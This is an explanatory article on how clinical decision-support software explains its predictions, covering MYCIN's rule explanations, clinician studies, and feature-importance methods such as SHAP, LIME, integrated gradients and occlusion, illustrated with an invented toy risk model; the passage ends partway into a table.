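# Feature importance, rule-based explanations and available-input displays in clinical decision support

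## What is an explanation in clinical decision support?

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a doctor or nurse a prediction or recommendation about a patient. Hospitals have long used simple versions, such as early warning scores, which turn a patient's pulse, breathing rate and other vital signs into points. Staff respond when the total passes a threshold. Newer systems use machine learning, in which an algorithm uses the records of past patients to build a model that combines the measurements, so nobody has to choose the points by hand. Each measurement that goes into the model is called a feature.

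A clinical decision support model often outputs a risk. Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* that a predicted 15% risk of death within 30 days should mean that about 15 of every 100 patients given that figure die within 30 days. The figure describes a group, but the clinician is treating one patient and may well want to know where the 15% came from before acting on it.

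In clinical decision support, an explanation is information the software shows beside its output to help clinicians assess it. Feature importance scores how much each feature affected the output. A rule-based explanation is an if-then statement, or a small decision tree, that gives the model's logic exactly or approximately. An available-input display lists which patient data the system had when it produced the output, and which were missing or out of date.

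### An invented model

A toy model, invented for this example and not based on patient data, makes the differences easier to see. It estimates the risk that a hospital patient will deteriorate, using three yes-or-no features: fast breathing, high lactate (an acid that can build up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen) and oxygen treatment.

The risk is 5% with no warning signs. Fast breathing and high lactate each add 10 percentage points alone, but 40 together. Oxygen treatment always adds 5 points. The system alerts staff when the risk reaches 30%.

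| Fast breathing | High lactate | Oxygen treatment | Risk | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 5% | No |
| No | No | Yes | 10% | No |
| Yes | No | No | 15% | No |
| No | Yes | No | 15% | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | 20% | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | 20% | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | 45% | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 50% | Yes |

The example patient has all three signs, so the risk is 5 + 40 + 5 = 50% and the system alerts. Twenty of the 40 points are added only when fast breathing and high lactate occur together. Statisticians call this extra effect an interaction, and interactions cause much of the difficulty in explaining predictions.

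### Why many models cannot be read directly

The toy model is an interpretable model because anyone can read the table and see how each output arises. Short scoring tables and small decision trees are interpretable in the same way. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI to Promote Health Care Professional Acceptance and Use* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 22 studies, also counts logistic regression as interpretable. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it to a probability. The review places deep learning among the "black boxes".

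An engineer can print every number in a neural network, but the network is still a black box because there may be millions of them, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything a clinician would recognise, such as a high lactate. Models that add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees have a similar problem, even if each tree is readable on its own. Size alone can make a model unreadable. With twenty yes-or-no features instead of three, the table above would need more than a million rows.

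Developers use post hoc explanations for these models, which a separate procedure computes after training. Examples include Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features, and simple rules fitted to a complex model's outputs.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers the output for one patient, such as why this patient's risk is 50%. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all patients, for example that high lactate raises the risk much more when breathing is fast. A global explanation can be accurate but of little help at the bedside. Lactate strongly affects the toy model's output overall, but a patient with fast breathing, oxygen treatment and normal lactate has a 20% risk that comes entirely from other things.

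### What clinicians want an explanation for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, put the question to ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and included an imagined case in which the software and the clinician disagreed. The intensive care staff imagined an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest that they had not suspected. The emergency staff imagined a patient who looked generally well but whom the system ranked as high risk.

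One reason the clinicians asked to see the features behind the output was to check it against their own judgment, especially where the two conflicted. A junior intensive care doctor said they could still use a number without an explanation, but would give it less weight in a decision than one they understood. A senior emergency clinician said that an unexplained conflict between the model and the current protocol would make staff "nervous". Seeing the features would also help clinicians decide whether to order another test, go back to the bedside or intervene.

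Clinicians also wanted to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, and Tonekaboni et al. report that this was what they mainly meant by explainability. This aim is somewhat at odds with using explanations to check predictions, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong prediction is useless for catching the error but may still help a clinician defend the decision afterwards.

The clinicians also wanted to know when not to rely on the system. They did not expect perfect accuracy, and they would accept a weaker model if they could see why it fell short, for instance because it lacked part of the patient's history. They were asking for information about the model's inputs, which feature importance scores do not obviously provide.

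Clinicians did not always want more detail. One senior clinician thought that when something is on a computer, "the assumption is that somebody had already figured it out." Examples of similar patients, which some researchers offer as explanations, had little appeal in intensive care or the emergency department, where time is short. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that highlighting a patient's age is no use if staff would do the same thing at any age. But clinicians treated a score for the model's certainty as a sort of explanation in itself.

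The interviews covered only ten people, a convenience sample who already knew something about machine learning. None of them was reacting to a working tool during a shift. The interview guide also included a direct question about whether the top measurements driving a prediction would be useful, and it is hard to say no to that. The interviews are good evidence of the purposes an explanation might serve, but poor evidence of how many clinicians share them.

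Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their larger review. In eleven of the 22 studies, health professionals cared about which features went into a particular output and how much each one counted, and the reviewers judged that professionals care more about local than global explanation. The 22 studies include the Toronto interviews, so the review does not independently confirm them. Liu and colleagues also quote a doctor who could do without seeing the parameters for each prediction, as long as doctors knew which parameters the model included.

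### When the explanation was the reasoning

Physicians were asking for explanations well before hospitals used machine learning. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that identified the bacteria causing severe infections and recommended antibiotics. MYCIN was an expert system whose medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules that the researchers had obtained from specialists.

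MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to the retrospective chapter *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule being considered, written in the programming language LISP. The team realised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. They were further encouraged by a 1973 essay by Gorry, who had worked on a program for kidney failure at MIT. Gorry argued that such a program must give its reasons in terms physicians understand, and that it must identify both the steps of a deduction and the facts it used, so that an expert could correct either. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added another command, HOW.

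Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how MYCIN explained its reasoning. The programmers composed every rule from a library of 60 basic elements, each with an English template, so MYCIN could translate a rule into English by filling in the templates. The program also recorded each goal it had pursued, the rules it had tried, and why any rule had failed.

In one consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN prints the rule it is applying. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the infection did not begin in hospital, the rule gives strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut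 bacteria. Typing WHY again moves up one level, to the reason for determining the family, which is to identify the organism. Typing HOW moves down, to the way MYCIN established a condition. For the organism's ability to grow with or without oxygen, MYCIN prints the result of another rule. For the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

That last reply contains no rule. It traces a conclusion back to an input, which matters if the physician typed the wrong thing.

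MYCIN explained its reasoning by printing the rules it ran. The English text was translated directly from the instructions the program executed, so it could hardly misdescribe the reasoning. But the rules did not include their medical justification, as Clancey found when he tried to teach students from them, described in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. For example, one rule bars the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. The program did not contain that reason, so MYCIN could show that it had followed the rule but could not explain why the rule was a good one.

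Physicians of the time still valued explanation highly. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, a survey first published in 1981, Teach and Shortliffe had 146 physicians rate fifteen demands on a computer consultant from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions ranked highest, with an average of 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45, so physicians on the whole did not require it. The sample leaned towards physicians interested in the subject, since 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing and the rest were the 41% who replied from a group of Stanford-affiliated doctors. Still, the preference makes sense because physicians bear the moral and legal responsibility for acting on the advice, as *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* notes.

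A complex learned model contains no such rules to print. It computes the risk, and a post hoc method generates an explanation of how it did so. That explanation can be wrong about medicine, as a MYCIN rule could be, but it can also be wrong about the model, which MYCIN's users hardly had to worry about. Interpretable models avoid this problem because the explanation on the screen can still be what produced the output.

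### Three separate questions

People also ask questions other than WHY and HOW. Lim and Dey found this when they studied context-aware applications, which sense something about a user's situation and act on it. They listed eight types of question, and Lim (2019) later applied the list to the design of explainable AI. The toy model can illustrate all eight.

| Type | What the user is asking | Answer for the example patient |
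|---|---|---|
| What | What is the output? | A risk of 50%, with an alert |
| Why | Why this output? | Fast breathing and high lactate occur together |
| Why not | Why not a different output? | The risk is not below 30% because both signs are present |
| How to | What would produce a given output? | Fast breathing with high lactate always produces an alert |
| What if | What would happen with other inputs? | With normal lactate the risk would be 20%, with no alert |
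| Inputs | Which data does the system use? | Breathing, lactate and oxygen treatment |
| Outputs | What can the system produce? | A risk between 5% and 50%, with or without an alert |
| Certainty | How sure is the output? | The toy model has no measure of this |

Inputs and Why are separate types of explanation here, because a clinician can know every item of data the system had and still not know what it did with them. The two are easy to confuse, since any answer to Why will mention some inputs.

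In clinical decision support, it helps to distinguish three kinds of information. An available-input display shows which data the system had, feature importance shows which data influenced the output, and a rule gives the clinician the logic that led from the data to the output.

For the example patient, an available-input display might show a breathing rate from ten minutes ago, a lactate result from four hours ago and a current record of oxygen treatment. The clinician can see that the lactate result may be out of date. The display does not show that lactate affects this model's output more than oxygen treatment does.

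Feature importance would divide the 45 points that separate this patient from one with no warning signs. Five clearly belong to oxygen treatment. The other 40 come from breathing and lactate, but 20 of those arise only from the combination, so any split of them between the two signs depends on a convention. Under any convention, the clinician sees how the features rank and how many points each one gets, but not that breathing and lactate interact.

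The rule "if breathing is fast and lactate is high, then alert" supplies that fact and matches all eight rows of the table. It correctly omits oxygen treatment, which never switches the alert on or off in this model. Feature importance is also correct in giving oxygen 5 points, because it describes the size of the risk, while the rule describes the alert. A clinician who sees both explanations on a screen needs to know which is which, because they seem to conflict.

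Under a narrow definition, a list of available data is not an explanation, because it describes what went into the model and not how the model works. But the clinicians in Toronto wanted to know when a model had worked without part of a patient's history, which a feature ranking or a rule may not show. The missing data may not be obvious from the output either, because many systems fill in a missing value with an estimate and still produce a risk figure.

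## How is feature importance calculated?

Feature importance methods score each sign to account for the 45 percentage points between the toy patient's 50% risk and the 5% risk of a patient with no signs. They differ in how they treat the 20 points that come from the interaction between fast breathing and high lactate.

Most of the methods replace some of the patient's values with values from elsewhere, run the model again and record how much the output changes. For the toy patient, the replacement values can come from a reference patient with no signs, but a different reference patient would give different scores.

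### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who earned them together. When his method is applied to a prediction, the features are the players and the change in risk is the winnings.

The calculation starts with the reference patient's signs and replaces them one at a time with the real patient's, crediting each sign with the resulting rise in risk. The credit depends on the order in which the signs are replaced: fast breathing adds 10 points if lactate is still normal, but 30 if lactate is already high. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order (six orders for three signs).

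| Order of adding the signs | Fast breathing | High lactate | Oxygen treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing, lactate, oxygen | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Breathing, oxygen, lactate | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Lactate, breathing, oxygen | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Lactate, oxygen, breathing | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Oxygen, breathing, lactate | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Oxygen, lactate, breathing | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| **Average** | **20** | **20** | **5** |

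Each row adds up to 45, so the averages do too. With the 5% start they make 50%.

The general formula saves work by grouping the orders that give the same credit:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, and n is the number of features.
- S is a set of other features that are already switched on, and |S| is how many it contains. The sum Σ runs over every such set, including the empty one.
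- v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the patient's values and the rest have the reference values.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in output when feature i joins S.
- The exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller one down to 1, so 3! is 6. By convention 0! is 1.
- The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

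For fast breathing, S can be any of four sets.

| Already switched on | Share of orders | Risk before and after | Rise | Share × rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2/6 | 5% to 15% | 10 | 3.33 |
| Lactate | 1/6 | 15% to 45% | 30 | 5.00 |
| Oxygen | 1/6 | 10% to 20% | 10 | 1.67 |
| Lactate and oxygen | 2/6 | 20% to 50% | 30 | 10.00 |

The last column adds up to 20.

Averaging over orders, which is Shapley's rule, is the only method with all four properties listed in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026). The scores add up to the whole difference. Two features that always make the same difference get the same score. A feature that never changes the output gets zero. If a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. In the toy model, breathing and lactate always make the same difference, so they have to share the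 20 interaction points equally.

People seem to find that even split natural. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 online participants a small decision tree in which fever and cough together raised the risk of a disease from 20 to 80. When asked to divide the 60-point increase between the two symptoms, participants most often split it equally. This is only modest support for Shapley's rule, because the example had just two features, and their roles matched.

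### How SHAP estimates the values

The toy model needs eight runs, one for each combination of signs. Each extra feature doubles the number of runs, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. The hospital model in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) predicts death or transfer to intensive care from 55 features. These have about 36 quadrillion combinations, even before counting repeated measurements.

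SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, and the software library that runs them. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The simplest way to estimate the values is to average each feature's contribution over a random sample of feature orders. Halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

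Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP usually needs fewer runs of the model. The software makes copies of the patient's data with different sets of features switched off and runs the model on each copy. It then finds one score per feature so that the reference output plus the scores of the features left on is as close as possible to the model's output for each copy. With all features on, this sum must equal the patient's output exactly. Among copies with some features on and some off, the method gives most weight to those with only one feature on or only one off.

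This fit can be done by hand for the toy patient. When only breathing is switched on, the risk is 10 points above the start, which suggests a breathing score of 10. When only breathing is switched off, the risk is 30 points below the patient's 50%, which suggests a score of 30. The two copies have equal weight, so the best compromise is the average of the two scores, 20, which is also the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee proved that their weights produce the Shapley values for any model if the fit includes every combination. If the fit includes only a sample of combinations, the scores are estimates.

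Kernel SHAP uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any kind of model. For models made of decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues developed Tree SHAP, which is much faster. A tree ten levels deep checks at most ten features for any one patient, even if the model has 100, so huge numbers of combinations of features end up at the same leaf (the end of a branch, where the tree stores its output). Tree SHAP follows all the combinations down the tree at once and tracks what proportion of them reaches each leaf. It keeps a separate tally for each size of combination because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on size.

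Computation time then grows with the square of the tree's depth instead of doubling with each added feature. The software can also explain each tree separately and add up the results. Lundberg and colleagues report a time of 0.08 seconds for a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, which is fast enough to use at the bedside.

### What happens to features that are "left out"

In the toy model, switching off a sign means changing "yes" to "no". In a real model, lactate is a number with no obvious "off" value, and most models cannot run if it is missing. SHAP usually runs the model many times, each time with a different patient's lactate value, and averages the outputs.

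The average risk depends on which patients the lactate values come from. Suppose that 20% of all patients have high lactate, but 60% of patients with fast breathing do. Suppose also that the software's only input is that the patient is breathing fast, and that oxygen treatment is off throughout. If the software draws lactate values from all patients, the average risk is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 45 = 21%. If it draws them only from patients with fast breathing, the average is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 45 = 33%.

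Drawing from everyone is called the "interventional" or "marginal" approach, and drawing from similar patients is called the "conditional" approach. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent, which vital signs and blood results rarely are.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional average. This average is hard to estimate, and Kernel SHAP draws the left-out values as if the features were independent, according to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). Tree SHAP has two versions. The interventional version takes the left-out values from a background dataset of patients, and the SHAP documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000 of them. The path-dependent version needs no background data. When a tree splits on a left-out feature, the software follows both branches and weights them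 by how many training patients went each way. This version is meant to estimate the conditional average but does so imperfectly, according to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023).

By default, the library uses the interventional version if the developer supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. Two hospitals could therefore run the same model on the same patient with the same software and get different importance scores without either making a mistake.

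Borrowing values from a background dataset also changes the scores' starting point from the output for someone with no signs to the average output over the background patients. A normal lactate can then get a negative score because it lowers the output relative to that average.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model that only has to be accurate for cases similar to one patient. The software makes altered copies of the patient's data, runs the real model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. It then fits a linear model, which adds a fixed number of points for each feature to a starting value. Those points are the importance scores. A penalty for complexity favors linear models that use few features.

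Kernel SHAP is a form of LIME with weights chosen to produce Shapley values. LIME's usual weights are a rule of thumb, and changing them changes the importance scores. For the toy patient, LIME could use eight copies, one for each combination of signs, and halve a copy's weight for every sign that differs from the patient's. With no complexity penalty, the best-fitting linear model then gives breathing and lactate 23.3 points each and oxygen 5. If each difference instead cuts the weight to a tenth, breathing and lactate get 28.2 each. If all eight copies have equal weight, they get 20 each.

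With the halved weights, the scores add up to 51.7 points instead of 45. The linear model adds them to a starting risk of −3.9% and gives the patient a risk of 47.8%, while the real model gives 50%. A negative risk is impossible, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a linear model can produce any number.

One remedy is to fit the linear model to log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A risk of 50% is 0 in log-odds, and a risk of 5% is about −2.9. Any log-odds value corresponds to a valid probability. But the scores are then in log-odds too, which few clinicians think in.

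### Integrated gradients

A neural network's output usually changes smoothly with its inputs, which allows a different approach. The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature increases slightly and the others stay the same. Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, moves in a straight line from a baseline patient to the real one and averages the gradient along the way. It multiplies that average by the total change in the feature:

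IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here f is the model, x is the patient, x′ is the baseline, and xᵢ and x′ᵢ are their values for feature i. The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. The expression after the integral sign is the gradient at each point, and the integral averages it.

To try this on the toy model, let breathing (B), lactate (L) and oxygen (O) take any value from 0 to 1:

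risk = 5 + 10B + 10L + 20BL + 5O

The gradient for breathing is 10 + 20L. It rises steadily from 10 at the baseline, where L is 0, to 30 at the patient, where L is 1. It averages 20, so breathing gets a score of 20. Lactate also gets 20, and oxygen gets 5. The three scores add up to 45, as integrated gradients scores should.

These scores match the Shapley values here, but they don't always. If the interaction term were 20B²L, every row of the toy model's table would stay the same, but breathing would get 23.3 points and lactate 16.7. This is because the scores depend partly on the model's output at values such as B = 0.5, which no patient can have because the sign is either present or absent.

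Brown and colleagues used integrated gradients to explain their 55-feature model. The model uses measurements from many points in a hospital stay, so each measurement at each time gets its own score. They used the median of 100 randomly chosen training records as the baseline.

They then converted each score into the number of standard deviations above or below that patient's average score. In one example, the oxygen concentration delivered 25.8 hours after admission scored 4.5. This measurement stands out strongly from the others, but readers can't tell from the 4.5 alone how many points of risk it added. A measurement that raised the risk by less than the average would have a negative score.

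### Occlusion

Occlusion is the simplest of these methods. It changes one feature to its reference value, keeps the others fixed, and records how far the output falls. Changing the toy patient's breathing rate to normal lowers the predicted risk from 50% to 20%, so fast breathing scores 30. Changing lactate to normal also lowers the risk to 20%, so lactate scores 30 too. Changing the oxygen input to "not given" lowers the risk only to 45%, so oxygen scores 5.

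These scores add up to 65, although there are only 45 points to explain, because occlusion counts the 20 interaction points twice. Those points disappear if either breathing or lactate returns to normal, so each sign's score includes all 20.

The excess can be much larger in a real tool. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) explained predictions from QCancer, which estimates a person's risk of cancer. One of their invented patients is a 65-year-old woman who smokes 20 cigarettes a day and has indigestion, a poor appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer puts her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.9%. With a healthy 40-year-old woman as the baseline, occlusion gives 30.8 percentage points to difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to age and 22.1 to indigestion. These and the next three features add up to about 108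 points, more than three times her risk.

Each score still correctly describes the effect of changing one input. If she had no difficulty swallowing and everything else stayed the same, QCancer would estimate her risk at about 1%. But the scores are not shares of a whole, so a pie chart would misrepresent them.

Occlusion can also give too little credit. For example, a model might add 40 points to a patient's score if either of two blood tests is abnormal. If both are abnormal, replacing one result with a normal value doesn't change the score, so occlusion gives each test zero credit even though together they account for all 40 points. Shapley values would give each test 20 points.

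### One patient or a whole population

All the scores so far explain the output for one patient. Developers also calculate importance over a population, and these scores can rank features differently from the individual ones. *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness* describes an early warning system that shows both. For a patient with a 76.2% risk score for sepsis, the system shows a high breathing rate, a high pulse and a low level of the blood protein albumin as the main contributors.

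A hypothetical ward has 100 patients, all assessed with the toy model and the no-signs reference. Five have both fast breathing and high lactate, nobody else has high lactate, and 60 are receiving oxygen. Lactate scores 20 points in five patients, which averages 1 point across the ward. Oxygen scores 5 points in 60 patients, which averages 3. Oxygen therefore ranks above lactate for the ward, even though lactate counts four times as much for each of the five sickest patients.

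Averaging SHAP scores is only one way to measure population importance. Lundberg and colleagues describe three others:

- Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the patients and measures how much the model's errors increase.
- Gain adds up how much the splits on a feature reduced a tree model's errors during training.
- Split count is the number of times the trees split on the feature.

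Gain and split count are easy to obtain, but they can rank features incorrectly. Lundberg and colleagues show this by changing their fever-and-cough tree to add 10 points whenever the patient has a cough. Cough now matters more than fever, but both measures rank it lower. The new tree splits on cough first, so the split with the largest difference in output, between 10 and 90, is on fever.

Population measures based on SHAP normally average the scores' magnitudes, ignoring their signs. Otherwise, a feature that raises the predicted risk by 10 points in half the patients and lowers it by 10 in the other half would average zero and look irrelevant. For a single patient, though, the sign is useful because it shows the direction of the effect, which a chart of magnitudes would hide. For example, the QCancer patient's body mass index has an occlusion score of −2.2, so it lowered her predicted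 risk.

### Reading the charts

A bar chart has one bar for each feature, usually with the largest at the top. This one shows the toy patient's Shapley values:

```
Fast breathing    +20   ████████
High lactate      +20   ████████
Oxygen treatment   +5   ██
```

The bars show the ranking and the relative sizes, but not the starting point or the final risk. A waterfall chart adds both by placing the bars end to end. It reads from the bottom up:

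```
Risk                    0%        25%       50%
Fast breathing    +20               ████████
High lactate      +20       ████████
Oxygen treatment   +5     ██
Start: 5%
```

In the chart, oxygen raises the risk from 5% to 10%, lactate raises it to 30%, and breathing raises it to 50%. Only the first and last totals, 5% and 50%, are outputs of the model, because each step in between uses a feature's average credit. For example, the chart shows 30% after lactate, which is the alert threshold, but the model gives a risk of 20% for a patient with only the oxygen finding and high lactate.

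According to SHAP's documentation page *waterfall plot*, red bars in the library's waterfall plots mark features that raise the model's output, and blue bars mark features that lower it. The patient's value for each feature appears in grey beside the feature's name. If there would be more than ten rows, the software merges the smallest contributions into one.

For some common tree models, the axis is in log-odds by default, so bars of equal length can mean different changes in risk. A bar of +1 represents an increase in risk from 50% to about 73%, or from 5% to about 12.5%.

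The same page contains a puzzling result from a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply reduces the predicted chance. The waterfall chart doesn't show why, because it covers only that person. A plot of many people shows that a small capital gain lowers the model's prediction compared with having none. A clinician who sees an odd bar may likewise need to look at other patients to make sense of it.

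Percentages on a bar chart can be hard to interpret even when they are easy to read. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) tested mock-up screens with four doctors and four nurses from a German university hospital. One question asked which parameter had an importance of 80% for the recommendation. Both groups answered correctly, but they only had to find the right bar. One doctor wrote that importance "is not clear" and asked what consequences to draw from it.

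An importance percentage has several possible meanings, and the toy patient's fast breathing would get a different figure under each.

| Possible meaning | Fast breathing |
|---|---|
| Percentage points added to the risk | 20 |
| Share of the 45-point difference from the reference | 44% |
| Share of the final 50% risk | 40% |
| Size compared with the largest score | 100% |

A label of "importance 80%" could therefore mean that the feature accounts for 80% of the difference, or only that its bar is 80% as long as the longest one. It does not mean an 80% chance that the feature matters or that the recommendation is right, because none of these methods calculates that. Jung and colleagues designed their screens without reference to a particular algorithm, so there is no calculation to check for what their 80% meant. If the percentages on a real chart add up to more than 100, they cannot be shares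 of a total.

### What the score states

An importance score describes how the model behaves. A Shapley value of 20 for lactate means that changing this patient's lactate from the reference value to the recorded one raises the model's output by 20 points, averaged over all the orders in which the features can be added. This is true even if the prediction is badly wrong or the lactate result is a laboratory error.

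The score does not show that lactate made the patient ill. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from causal effect, which is what would happen if someone intervened in the world. Attribution scores measure causal effects only under assumptions about how the data were generated, and developers rarely state those assumptions. The same is true of SHAP's "interventional" setting, which intervenes only on the numbers fed into the model.

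A high score also does not identify a target for treatment. Difficulty swallowing has the largest score for the QCancer patient because it can be a symptom of cancer. A stent might relieve it, and QCancer would then calculate a far lower risk, but any tumour would still be there.

Treatments can also have high scores, as the delivered oxygen did in Brown and colleagues' example. Staff give oxygen to sicker patients, so a model can learn from hospital records that patients on oxygen do worse. Taking the toy patient off oxygen would lower the predicted risk from 50% to 45%, but could seriously harm the patient.

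## When does feature importance mislead?

The toy model's 5 points for oxygen are correct, but they would mislead anyone who took them as advice about oxygen. In many failures of feature importance, the software likewise calculates the score correctly, but the score measures something other than what the clinician wants to know.

### Features that record care

Hospital records reflect how staff treated patients as well as how ill the patients were, and a model learns from both. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes models that learned from pneumonia patients' records that those with asthma were less likely to die. Hospitals regarded patients with asthma as high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care, and this extra care, rather than the asthma itself, lowered their death rate. The models were meant to help decide who could safely stay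 out of hospital, so they might have kept out patients with asthma, who did well because they were admitted.

An importance chart for one of these patients would accurately show that asthma lowers the model's predicted risk. A clinician would probably notice, because this contradicts medical knowledge. A problem with the oxygen score is harder to notice because its direction looks sensible. The bar looks the same whether oxygen adds new information about the patient or only reflects a nurse's earlier decision that the patient is sick.

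Importance scores for tests can also mislead. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they are worried, so simply having a result may predict deterioration. If there is no result, the score may refer to a value that the software estimated.

Developers can leave out features that mainly reflect staff decisions, though this would probably make the model somewhat less accurate, or they can display treatments separately from measurements. A better method of dividing credit among features would not help, because every such method explains the model without changing it.

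### The choice of reference patient

The toy patient's scores of 20, 20 and 5 come from a comparison with someone who has no warning signs. Using a different reference patient gives different Shapley values, even though the model and the toy patient stay the same.

| Reference patient | Reference risk | Fast breathing | High lactate | Oxygen treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signs | 5% | 20 | 20 | 5 |
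| High lactate only | 15% | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| Fast breathing only | 15% | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| Oxygen treatment only | 10% | 20 | 20 | 0 |

If the reference patient already has high lactate, lactate explains none of the difference between the two patients. Breathing then gets all 20 interaction points as well as its own 10.

Every row is correct. The top row shows why this patient's risk is higher than that of someone with no signs, and the second shows why it is higher than that of someone whose only sign is high lactate. An intensive care doctor might well prefer the second comparison. But a reader could wrongly take lactate's zero to mean that lactate doesn't matter for this patient, when a normal lactate would cut the predicted risk from 50% to 20%.

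Real systems often average over a background dataset, which makes the effect harder to spot. If a hospital moves a tool from the emergency department to intensive care and updates the background dataset to match, the feature importance charts can change even if the model stays the same.

It may not be obvious which baseline to use for integrated gradients. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, tried two, one with every feature at its average and one with every feature at its minimum. The minimum generally worked better in their tests, but they saw no way to know this in advance without detailed knowledge of the data and the model.

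A partial remedy is to print the comparison beside the chart, for example "compared with the average patient in this unit". The clinician then knows which comparison the chart uses, though not whether it is the best one.

### Correlated features

Suppose a model predicts a 45% risk if lactate is high and 5% if it is normal. The model also receives bicarbonate, a blood measurement that tends to fall as acid builds up, but does not use it. 20% of patients have high lactate, and exactly the same patients have low bicarbonate. The average predicted risk is 13%, so for a patient with both signs, an explanation must account for the 32 percentage points between 13% and 45%.

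| Approach | High lactate | Low bicarbonate |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 32 | 0 |
| Conditional | 16 | 16 |

The marginal approach draws left-out values from all patients, so bicarbonate gets no credit. The conditional approach draws them from similar patients. When bicarbonate is low, every similar patient has high lactate, so adding bicarbonate first raises the expected risk from 13% to 45%. Whichever feature is added first gets all 32 points, so each gets 16 when averaged over both orders.

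The conditional scores would mislead a clinician who suspected an error in the bicarbonate result, because the chart gives bicarbonate half the credit even though correcting the result would not change the prediction.

The marginal approach has a different weakness, which is that it can combine values no patient could have together. For example, it might pair this patient's systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) of 80 with another patient's diastolic pressure (the lower one) of 95. The model never saw anything like these readings in training, so its output for them means very little. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for calculating conditional Shapley values, gives this as one reason marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on each other.

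Specialists disagree about which approach to use. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, calls the conditional approach "fundamentally unsound" from a causal perspective and prefers the marginal one. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. The better approach differed between their examples from credit scoring and biological research.

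The marginal approach seems the better default for a clinician checking a prediction, because the clinician wants to know what the software used. A researcher looking for signs of a disease might reasonably want a method that also assigns part of the importance to bicarbonate.

Scoring correlated features as a group avoids some of the difficulty. Lactate and bicarbonate together get 32 points under both approaches, although the group score doesn't show which of them the model used. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that individual scores can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that group scores can succeed where individual ones fail.

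### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists from American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought comparing the raw scores was pointless, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction.

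Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four of them compare the top features on two lists, such as these invented ones for a single patient:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
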